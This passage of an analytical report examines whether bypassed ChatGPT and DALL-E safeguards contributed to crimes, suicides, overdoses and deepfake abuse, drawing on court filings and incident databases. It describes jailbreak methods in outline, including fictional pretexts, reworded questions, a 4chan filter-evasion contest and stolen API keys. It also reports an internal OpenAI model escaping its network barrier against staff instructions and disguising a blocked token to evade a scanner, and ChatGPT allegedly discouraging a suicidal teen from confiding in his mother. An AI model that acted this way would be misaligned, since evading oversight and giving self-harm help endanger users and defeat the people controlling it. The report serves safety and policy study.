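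In one simple example, Deron Lewis-Payne, 23, walked into an i3Bank branch in Omaha, Nebraska, on February 10, threatened two employees with a gun and left with about $9,175. He spent some of it on clothes and shoes at a mall. *Chiede a ChatGPT come rapinare una banca* (Ripoli, 2026) reports that cameras had clearly recorded his face, clothes and car. When investigators found him, he admitted driving the car but denied the robbery, then agreed to let them search his phone.

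The phone contained questions to ChatGPT about how quickly the police respond and about the gun and its ammunition, and a Google Maps search for directions to the bank. This evidence made it very hard for him to claim that he had only driven past. On August 13, 2026, a federal court sentenced him to 121 months in prison, followed by five years of supervised release.

News reports don't include ChatGPT's answers, so it isn't known whether it refused any of the robber's questions. He didn't wear a mask, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Überfall geht schief* concludes that the AI wasn't much help to him. He also used Google Maps to plan the robbery. Headlines saying the robbery was "planned with ChatGPT" therefore overstate what the evidence supports.

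Chat logs are weaker evidence when innocent people write similar things. Federal prosecutors faced this problem in their case against Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver accused of lighting a brush fire in the hills above Los Angeles early on January 1, 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smoldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*).

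The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accused the Los Angeles fire suspect of destroying property by fire. The federal statute requires malice, so prosecutors had to prove his state of mind, and his ChatGPT conversations seemed to offer a record of it. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) cites a federal agent's testimony that, months before the fire, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and cursed at it when it responded that the scenes were too violent.

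Rinderknecht got at least one picture of the rich watching the world burn, which investigators described as cartoony. If he got it by rewording a request that ChatGPT had declined, he may have jailbroken the image generator. That would make this the only one of the six cases with a plausible jailbreak, but the picture couldn't have helped him start a fire. According to Ammon News' *ChatGPT prompts surface in case against Florida man*, officials included his conversations in the complaint as evidence of his mindset, without claiming that they had led to the fire.

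On the night of the fire, while trying to reach the emergency services, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said yes and explained why. The question could come from an arsonist preparing an excuse or a careless smoker in a panic. An investigator's affidavit had ruled out a cigarette as the cause. But the defense lawyer, Steven Haney, said that the prosecution presented a cigarette theory at the retrial, after previously saying that a lighter started the fire.

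The first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, after two days of deliberation, with ten of the twelve jurors favoring acquittal. TechSpot reports that one juror said the ChatGPT logs didn't prove anything and that she talked to the chatbot all the time. She was angry that prosecutors had treated the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. According to KEYT, another juror found "a lot of holes" in the case. The law professor Laurie Levenson told the Daily Journal that jurors at a retrial would want solid evidence, not just inferences.

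At the retrial, a second jury convicted Rinderknecht of destroying property by fire and of arson on November 20, 2026, after 14 days. He faces between five and 40 years in prison, with sentencing set for March 17, 2027. The logs had not been enough to convict him at the first trial, and Eastman reports that jurors at the retrial cited his own testimony as key evidence.

The weight a chat log deserves as evidence depends on how much more likely a guilty person is to have written it than an innocent one. Huge numbers of people ask for pictures of burning cities, and almost none of them set fires. Far fewer ask how quickly the police respond and then look up directions to a bank that is robbed by a man who looks like them. Prosecutors can present either kind of message dramatically, and the juror who used ChatGPT every day was probably better able than most to tell them apart.

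### When OpenAI calls the police

A chat log can also reach the police before a crime. In August 2026, an arrest in Florida followed a report from OpenAI to the FBI. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have made a similar report in June 2025. An arrest doesn't prove that an attack would have followed, and OpenAI has an interest in publicizing its successful reports. Still, monitoring can catch people whom refusals don't stop, including those who never try a jailbreak.

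It is hard to decide how readily OpenAI should report people, because so few of those who write about violence commit any. Suppose the company flags 10,000 accounts in a year and ten of their owners are planning an attack. If its reviewers report 80% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else, the police will hear about eight attackers and roughly 500 harmless people. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or much worse. Some of the harmless people will be novelists, and others will be people in distress, for whom a visit from armed officers could be dangerous.

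That doesn't excuse what happened with Van Rootselaar. If the whistleblowers are right, OpenAI's own reviewers had read her conversations and wanted to call the police, so the company was deciding about one person who frightened its staff, rather than about thousands of flagged accounts. Preventing one school shooting would easily justify eight unnecessary police visits, and perhaps 500. But people who expect to be reported to the police may also take their violent thoughts to a model on their own computer, which nobody monitors.

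## Did bypassed safeguards contribute to suicides and overdoses?

In one lawsuit over a suicide, both sides say that the user got around ChatGPT's safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company replied in November that he had disguised his reasons for asking about self-harm. This case is closer to an example of serious harm following a jailbreak than any violent crime linked to ChatGPT, although much of what his parents allege did not require a jailbreak.

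### Adam Raine's conversations

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC wrote for his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By December he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that from January it answered his questions about suicide methods in detail, sometimes adding information about a crisis service.

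The March 21 exchange matters most for judging whether Adam jailbroke ChatGPT. After answering a direct question about methods, ChatGPT offered to help him get the details right if he was asking for a piece of writing, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, it at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it gave him the information. Early the next morning, he told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide. His parents allege that he had followed its instructions.

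He used no cover story in the last conversation, three weeks later. According to his parents, he made his intentions plain, and ChatGPT replied that it understood but still answered his practical questions. They also allege that it had advised him in the preceding weeks not to confide in his mother.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI's lawyers said he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings.

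OpenAI's count of referrals is consistent with the complaint. Edelson PC counts 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, or roughly a dozen mentions for every referral, although one message can contain several mentions. A referral also helps much less if the dangerous answer comes with it or in the next message. The firm says that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. The same software gave a risk score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which should have caused the most alarm.

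Adam's parents chose the passages in the complaint. OpenAI calls those passages selective in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) and says it gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, which suggests the parents don't expect the part they would unseal to hurt their case.

### Was it a jailbreak?

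The March 21 exchange fits the definition. ChatGPT held back until Adam gave a false reason for asking, then gave him help that OpenAI says it had trained its models to withhold since early 2023. Both sides say he hid his purpose, so this report treats the bypass as established.

But Adam needed only one sentence to get past the safeguards, not a long script like DAN, and ChatGPT had given him the idea for it. His parents' lawyers argue that ChatGPT taught him to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI could fairly reply that ChatGPT was offering to help writers and did not tell him to lie. But by then he had been discussing his own suicidal thoughts with it for three months, so there was little reason to believe him.

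The parties also dispute how much of a safeguard was left to bypass. Edelson PC says that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content until May 2024, when the company replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. The firm says OpenAI then took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. But the firm also quotes an instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm, so under these rules ChatGPT could talk about suicide but still wasn't supposed to give practical help.

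Adam's parents allege that he used the output within a day, and that what ChatGPT told him was also relevant to how he died. But by the night of his death, ChatGPT was answering him without a pretext, so he may not have needed the bypass to get the information.

Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without ChatGPT. Adam could have found the facts elsewhere. His earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI emphasizes, show that he was already at risk, but not that he would have died anyway. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, and a timely conversation with a parent can help. The alleged advice against confiding in his mother is therefore at least as serious as the practical information, and he didn't need to trick ChatGPT to get that advice.

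### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it offers an answer that breaks its rules. (It refers people in the United States to 988, a crisis line that anyone can call or text, and people in Britain to Samaritans, on 116 123.) OpenAI also said that its classifiers had failed to block some content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

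The company didn't explain why long conversations have this effect. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of friendly exchanges, the conversation contains many examples of the model going along with the user, and these may outweigh what it learned in training. Some jailbreaks fill a prompt with such examples, and a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night could do something similar by accident.

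Edelson PC points out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on OpenAI's own single-prompt test of self-harm instructions. In a later OpenAI test with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. The later test also used harder conversations, so their length may not explain the whole drop. But even that test involved far fewer messages than Adam's use of ChatGPT, which his parents say eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

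When safeguards fail after months of ordinary conversation, OpenAI has no jailbreak script to patch. Responsibility also differs, because someone who jailbreaks a model is trying to defeat a safeguard, while someone who keeps talking is using the product as OpenAI intended. Unsurprisingly, OpenAI's lawyers emphasize Adam's disguised requests, and his parents' lawyers emphasize the long conversations.

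The months of earlier conversation and the excuse probably both contributed to the answer on March 21. OpenAI could try to separate their effects by sending the same few messages to GPT-4o many times, each in a new conversation. If the model usually refused, the earlier conversation probably mattered more, but if it usually complied, the excuse alone was enough.

### Is getting around a safeguard a legal defense?

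OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use. Gizmodo reports that the company cited its rules on users' ages, self-harm and bypassing safety measures. According to heise online's *OpenAI*, the company argues that it is no longer responsible because he violated the terms by circumventing the safeguards. In the filing, quoted in a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also relied on a clause in which users agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth, but that clause has little to do with this case, since his parents aren't complaining that ChatGPT misinformed him.

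"Unforeseeable" may be the most important word in the filing, because under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and was the sole cause of the harm. A teenager pretending that a question is for a story is hardly extraordinary, and ChatGPT had raised that possibility itself. OpenAI probably has a better chance arguing that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, or that others share the fault, which could reduce the damages.

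Adam's age also weakens the argument from the terms of use. California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. OpenAI's August 2025 post describes extra protections for users under 18, which shows that the company knew it had such users. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16.

The wider litigation has grown quickly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a court had combined several cases into a single California proceeding by February. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company on October 14.

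In late 2026, the families suing OpenAI were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). An earlier ruling gives them some encouragement. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, notes that a judge let most claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead and rejected its free-speech argument. But OpenAI makes a different argument, that a user who gets around a safeguard is responsible for what follows.

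### Sam Nelson and the other cases

A possible bypass also preceded a fatal overdose. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from California, died in May 2025 after taking a combination of substances. SFGate reported in January 2026, using chat logs from his mother, that ChatGPT had refused to answer his question about a drug in November 2023 but became much more willing to advise him over the next 18 months. In one exchange, it warned him that a combination was unsafe, then gave him advice after he reworded the question to describe a smaller amount.

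That rewording may have been a jailbreak, but a less clear one than Adam's. It was a bypass if Nelson changed the words only to get past the warning. But if he really meant to take less, he had asked a different question, which some drug charities would also have answered to try to make his drug use less dangerous. The gradual change over 18 months looks more like the result of safeguards weakening, or of a change in OpenAI's models, than of a clever prompt.

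His case passes the four-part test only if the answer he used on the night he died came from a bypass, and if he would otherwise have taken something less dangerous. The logs can help establish the first condition. The second is hard to establish, because he was already using drugs and could have found advice about them on internet forums. But advice from a chatbot that remembers a user's habits may seem more trustworthy than a stranger's post, especially to someone who also relies on it for homework.

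Another possible bypass appears in one of the seven suits that Fortune (2025) reported in November. The family of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, alleges that ChatGPT helped him before his suicide. According to press accounts of their complaint, it hesitated over a practical question, then answered after he gave an innocent reason for asking. This resembles the exchange with Adam, but ChatGPT would have had less cause for suspicion if many people might honestly give the same reason, though that also depends on what Lacey had already told it.

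Most of the other suits center on agreement and encouragement, and those claims don't depend on a bypass:

- The family of Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student who, PolitiFact reports, had also started with homework, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him before his suicide.
- A Lebanese father blames dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son, according to The San Francisco Focal. This appears to be one of three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.
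- A mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.

If these allegations are true, better defenses against jailbreaks would have done little to protect any of these people or the victim of the Connecticut killing.

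### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including safety notifications to parents about their children's use of ChatGPT. In February 2026 it announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to receive notifications. These measures don't depend on ChatGPT refusing a request, so they could help even when a user has bypassed its safeguards. They also fill a gap in OpenAI's procedures, since as of August 2025 the company did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

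The company also retrained its models. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, the share of responses that met the company's standards in suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91% with an update to GPT-5. OpenAI said the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. In a review of more than 1,800 answers by outside experts, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

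Even a small failure rate could affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The 9% of test responses that fell short don't show how many of these people would get dangerous help, because a test may use harder cases than most real conversations and a response can fall short without giving such help.

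A change in May 2026 dealt more directly with what went wrong on March 21. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret requests using earlier warning signs, including those in notes carried over from other conversations. With a record of the user's distress, the model should be less likely to accept a sudden claim to be writing a story. OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, when the signs were spread over several conversations.

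Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting points. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of responses, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI ran the tests itself on conversations designed to imitate dangerous situations, so the tests measure ChatGPT's responses, not their effect on users. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. The notes also can't help when someone has never told ChatGPT about their distress or opens a new account.

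For those users, ChatGPT has to treat the request itself with caution, whatever reason they give. This needn't hinder honest writers much. A novelist may need help with a character's grief or the family's dialogue afterwards, but a scene about suicide almost never needs instructions that would work.

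## Were people harmed by images made through bypassed filters?

The singer Taylor Swift was almost certainly harmed by images made through bypassed filters. In January 2024, fake sexual images of her spread across social media, and reporters traced them to people who were evading the filters on Microsoft Designer, a free image tool that ran on an OpenAI model. A year later, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of breaking into its OpenAI service, bypassing the filters and making thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

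Written instructions cause harm only if someone follows them. A person who gets a bomb recipe from a jailbroken chatbot still needs materials, some skill and the will to go through with it, and the recipe has to be right. To harm a real woman with a fake nude, the maker only has to post it. The image doesn't have to be accurate, so the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured in jailbroken text doesn't protect the victim. The maker can also see at once whether an attempt has worked, throw away any number of failures and keep one picture.

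This changes the second part of the four-part test, whether anyone used the output. For a sexual image, it comes down to whether anyone shared it. A picture that never leaves its maker's computer may still wrong the woman in it, but serious harm, as defined at the start, involves spreading it. (Some images work more like instructions. The passports that scammers had ChatGPT forge could do no damage until they fooled somebody.)

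### A game on 4chan

The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the Swift images to a contest on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The challenge was to get lewd pictures of famous women out of image generators whose filters were meant to prevent it, including OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. Users complimented one another's results and asked for the prompts. One complained of getting a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of a nude, so the filters were still blocking some of what users wanted.

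The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on January 6. The images were on Telegram by January 17 and on X a day later. Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* cites The Verge's report that one image stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. X then blocked all searches for her name for several days.

Swift's representatives didn't respond to Bloomberg News, so we don't have her own account of the damage. But fake pornography of a real person, seen on that scale, is abuse by almost any standard. Her fans flooded X with harmless pictures of her to bury the fakes, which is help that few victims have. Graphika found that the same 4chan community targeted many other actresses, singers and politicians, several of them more often than Swift. Bloomberg News names Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson among the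 targets.

### Did an OpenAI model draw them?

According to The New York Times, OpenAI said the images didn't come from its tools. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports a narrower denial, which ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Designer was a separate Microsoft product, powered by OpenAI's DALL-E 3 according to VentureBeat. The narrower denial could therefore be true even if OpenAI's model generated every image.

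The evidence for Designer's role comes mainly from the technology site 404 Media. Its article *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traces the viral images to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities. The site's first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, identified Designer only as "at least one tool" that the Telegram group used, so the group may have used others. Microsoft told reporters that it was investigating and had strengthened its safety systems to prevent similar images, which comes close to admitting that Designer was used. DALL-E 3 probably generated at least some of the images that spread, but confirming that a particular picture came from Designer would require Microsoft's logs.

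Shane Jones, an AI engineer at Microsoft, wrote to members of Congress and other officials in January 2024, asking them to look into the risks of DALL-E 3. GeekWire reported his claim that Microsoft had thwarted his attempt to expose a safety problem in the model. The 4chan users may have exploited a different problem.

Microsoft added protections to Designer within days of 404 Media's first report. Bloomberg News reported that people on 4chan were still asking for fake images of Swift on January 30, including at least one violent image. These requests don't show that anyone had bypassed the new protections.

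### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 was run more like a business. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole API keys, which work like long passwords for software, from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited content.

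Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the pictures. The software let people who couldn't program send requests to DALL-E with a stolen key. A stolen key doesn't turn off DALL-E's filters, but Microsoft alleges that the software also helped users get around them. The bypass therefore relied partly on software instead of a prompt, but it still counts under the four-part test.

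Stolen keys also weakened monitoring, the last layer of protection. When Microsoft confirms repeated abuse on an account, it normally emails the customer and may suspend the account, but here the customer was the victim of the theft.

The link to an OpenAI model is firmer in this case than in Swift's, because Microsoft ran the service and identifies the model as DALL-E. The harm is less certain. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its filings and didn't name the celebrities, to avoid exposing them further, so outsiders can't judge how explicit the pictures were. Microsoft also doesn't say where people posted them or how many others saw them. On the grading used for the other cases, the bypass is documented, because Microsoft provides a screenshot of the software and the addresses where the code was kept, but the injury to the celebrities is still alleged.

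Not everyone who used the stolen access made abusive images. Microsoft sued seven users under "Doe" names and accuses four of them of making intimate images of celebrities. The other three don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. The total number of users is unknown. The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single server passing on requests had more than 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

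Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. After the filings became public in January, people in the group's online channels posted the names, personal information and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason, it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, but kept the right to sue again.

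It isn't clear how the lawsuit ended. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, says the case led to the seizure of the group's domains and cut off its income, but mentions no judgment or arrest. The list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt that followed other operations, so Microsoft would probably have included an arrest here if it knew of one.

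Even a judgment might not have revealed much about the pictures, because Microsoft sued over hacking, copyright, trademarks, racketeering and interference with its property and contracts. Those claims mostly concern injuries to Microsoft, and the celebrities aren't parties to the case.

### Bypassed, missed or allowed

Some abuse of OpenAI's image and video tools involved no bypass. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users needed a living person's permission to use their likeness but could freely make videos of dead public figures. Some made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., which may well have hurt his family, and in October OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request.

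Sora videos also used the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, a living person who hadn't agreed to it. OpenAI expressed regret and tightened its safeguards. Its rules had forbidden the videos, but its filters failed to block them. Outsiders can't tell whether users had to trick the system or could simply ask.

Wired reported in December 2025 that people were using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, mostly without the women's consent. OpenAI's policy prohibited altering someone's likeness without permission, but Wired's reporters got bikini pictures with plain requests. OpenAI told them it had loosened some restrictions that year on images of adult bodies in nonsexual situations. Users were also sharing advice on prompts, so a few of the pictures may have required bypassing a filter.

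The racist pictures that 4chan users made with Bing's DALL-E 3 tool in October 2023 are harder to classify. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes a guide that explained how to make propaganda with the tool and recommended a picture of dark-skinned immigrants with knives chasing a white woman. Each element could appear in an ordinary film still, and a filter that looks for nudity or famous names would not catch it. The harm is also harder to trace because the picture is aimed at a whole group rather than one identifiable person.

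### Would the images have existed anyway?

Anyone with a good graphics card can run an open-weight image model at home without a company's filter. Fake pornography made with software has been a problem since at least 2017, as The New York Times notes, years before DALL-E 3. The spread of the Swift images also had little to do with the model. Platformer describes a pattern of groups organizing on Telegram and distributing their material on X, and an equally convincing picture from an open-weight model could have drawn the same 45 million views. Both cases are therefore weakest on the last part of the four-part test, whether the harm would have happened anyway.

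But Storm-2139's providers could charge for access even though open-weight models were free, so their customers must have seen some advantage in paying. Perhaps the pictures were better, or the customers didn't want to install anything. Some may just have wanted an expensive service cheaply, which would explain the three users who made nothing abusive.

The 4chan users had another reason not to switch. Cristina López G., the Graphika analyst, said they were motivated by the challenge of getting around safeguards and treated each new restriction as another obstacle to defeat. They would not have found that challenge in a model that refuses nothing. If Designer's filters had held, some users would have attacked another company's tool, some would have turned to open-weight models, and others would have got bored. Someone would very likely have made fake nudes of Swift eventually, but it is much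 less certain that they would have made these particular images, or that the next batch would have spread as far.

A filter that can be bypassed also stops more people than the argument from substitutes implies. Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women, often just by asking in a public reply. Most of those users would probably never have installed an image model or spent an evening searching for a prompt that worked. Some of the women affected are now suing xAI. In July, a federal judge in California let one group keep their names secret because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Kim (2026) in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

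Lawmakers have also started to target the easy substitutes. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that on August 1 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make sexualized images of others without their consent. Such a ban can do little about models that people run on their own computers. But people who can't or won't run one would have fewer alternatives to bypassing a mainstream tool's filters, so those filters would matter more than they did in 2024.

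## Does the small number of known cases mean little harm was done?

The small number of known cases is good evidence that jailbreaks of ChatGPT seldom led to serious harm. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because four years is a short time to observe one and ChatGPT was less capable for most of that period. People who accept the same cases still draw opposite conclusions from them.

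### Finding faults while they are cheap

OpenAI has concluded that releasing models makes them safer, an idea it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it couldn't predict in a lab all the ways people would abuse its models, so it had to learn from real use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) adds that if AI improves in small steps, each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a company that releases each one finds its faults while they do little damage.

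The history of public jailbreaks fits this argument quite well. Users spent 2023 tricking a weak model into swearing and describing napalm, which gave OpenAI years of practice at patching jailbreaks before it had a model that could hack into companies. If OpenAI had released no models until 2026, the first people to attack its safeguards would have had far more to gain.

But the argument works only if people notice the faults, the faults of weak models resemble those of strong ones, and the first bad failure is recoverable. OpenAI accepts part of this, saying in the same post that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and that it might then limit the model to trusted users.

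OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives a recent example from staff use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the barrier that kept it off the internet, then posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited use.

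This is a good argument for trying a model on a small scale first, but a weaker one for releasing it to the public, since OpenAI caught the problem before any release. OpenAI also learned from its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which it admitted to the next day, but in that case another company bore some of the harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also fairly calm about jailbreaks, for a different reason. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, they point out that the malicious part of a phishing attack is the web page or attachment, which the model isn't given. The email itself can look like any other, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. On this view, most misuse needs no jailbreak, and the best defenses are at the receiving end of attacks, such as spam filters and lists of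 dangerous websites. OpenAI's reports on banned accounts support their view.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some protections do belong in the model and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. Adam Raine's case supports the reply, because nothing comparable to a spam filter checks a chatbot's answer before a suicidal teenager reads it alone.

### What the record misses

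The number of known cases may be small partly because the evidence has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that proof arrives slowly in part because victims of AI-enabled fraud and abuse often don't report it, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. The review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed.

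Surveys can reach some victims whose cases were never reported. The review cites one that asked over 16,000 people in ten countries whether anyone had made fake intimate images of them, and 2.2% said yes. That is about 350 people, almost none of whom will have appeared in a newspaper. The figure covers every tool, though, and most of the victims probably don't know which one was used or whether its maker had tried to prevent such use.

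Hacking victims have the same difficulty. The review concludes that criminals and governments use AI in cyberattacks, but nobody can say whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection could also explain a recorded rise.

Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the March 2025 post for pushing the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a company treats a small number of recorded incidents as grounds for releasing a model, poor record-keeping makes its next release easier to justify.

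### How incidents get counted

Two public databases supply most of the counts. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI, which anyone can submit and its editors check. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors pass on news articles, so the database depends heavily on what about a hundred people happen to read.

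The other database belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then summarize each event and classify it as an "incident", in which harm happened, or a "hazard", in which it could have. OpenAI makes these models, so they help determine which of OpenAI's own failures are counted. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

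That total includes entries that aren't separate cases, but it also misses many cases. The monitor follows each event for four days, so later articles about it may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

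The summaries can also mislead. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* describes hackers using Claude and, "at times", ChatGPT to bypass guardrails. The investigators' reports don't document any bypass of an OpenAI model in that attack, but someone counting jailbreaks from summaries would still add one to ChatGPT's total.

Most harm never appears in a summary. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages: the harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize AI's part in it, a record has to survive, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. As a made-up example, if 70% of cases passed each stage, about 12% would pass all six (0.7<sup>6</sup>). A jailbreak case also has to pass a seventh stage, in which someone establishes that the user got around a safeguard. At the same rate, about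 8% would pass all seven.

Cases involving ChatGPT are probably more likely than most to be recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world, and it links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. Few products have so many journalists and lawyers looking for their failures. Sudden, visible harms are also more likely to be recorded than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone can report.

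Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 additions to the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July, a rise of 37%. The rise may reflect more dangerous AI, more people using it, or contributors sending in more articles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public attention increases reporting while familiarity reduces it, and that underreporting is probably by far the larger problem.

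New laws won't quickly fill the gap. The European Union and California require some AI developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires the reports to be made public.

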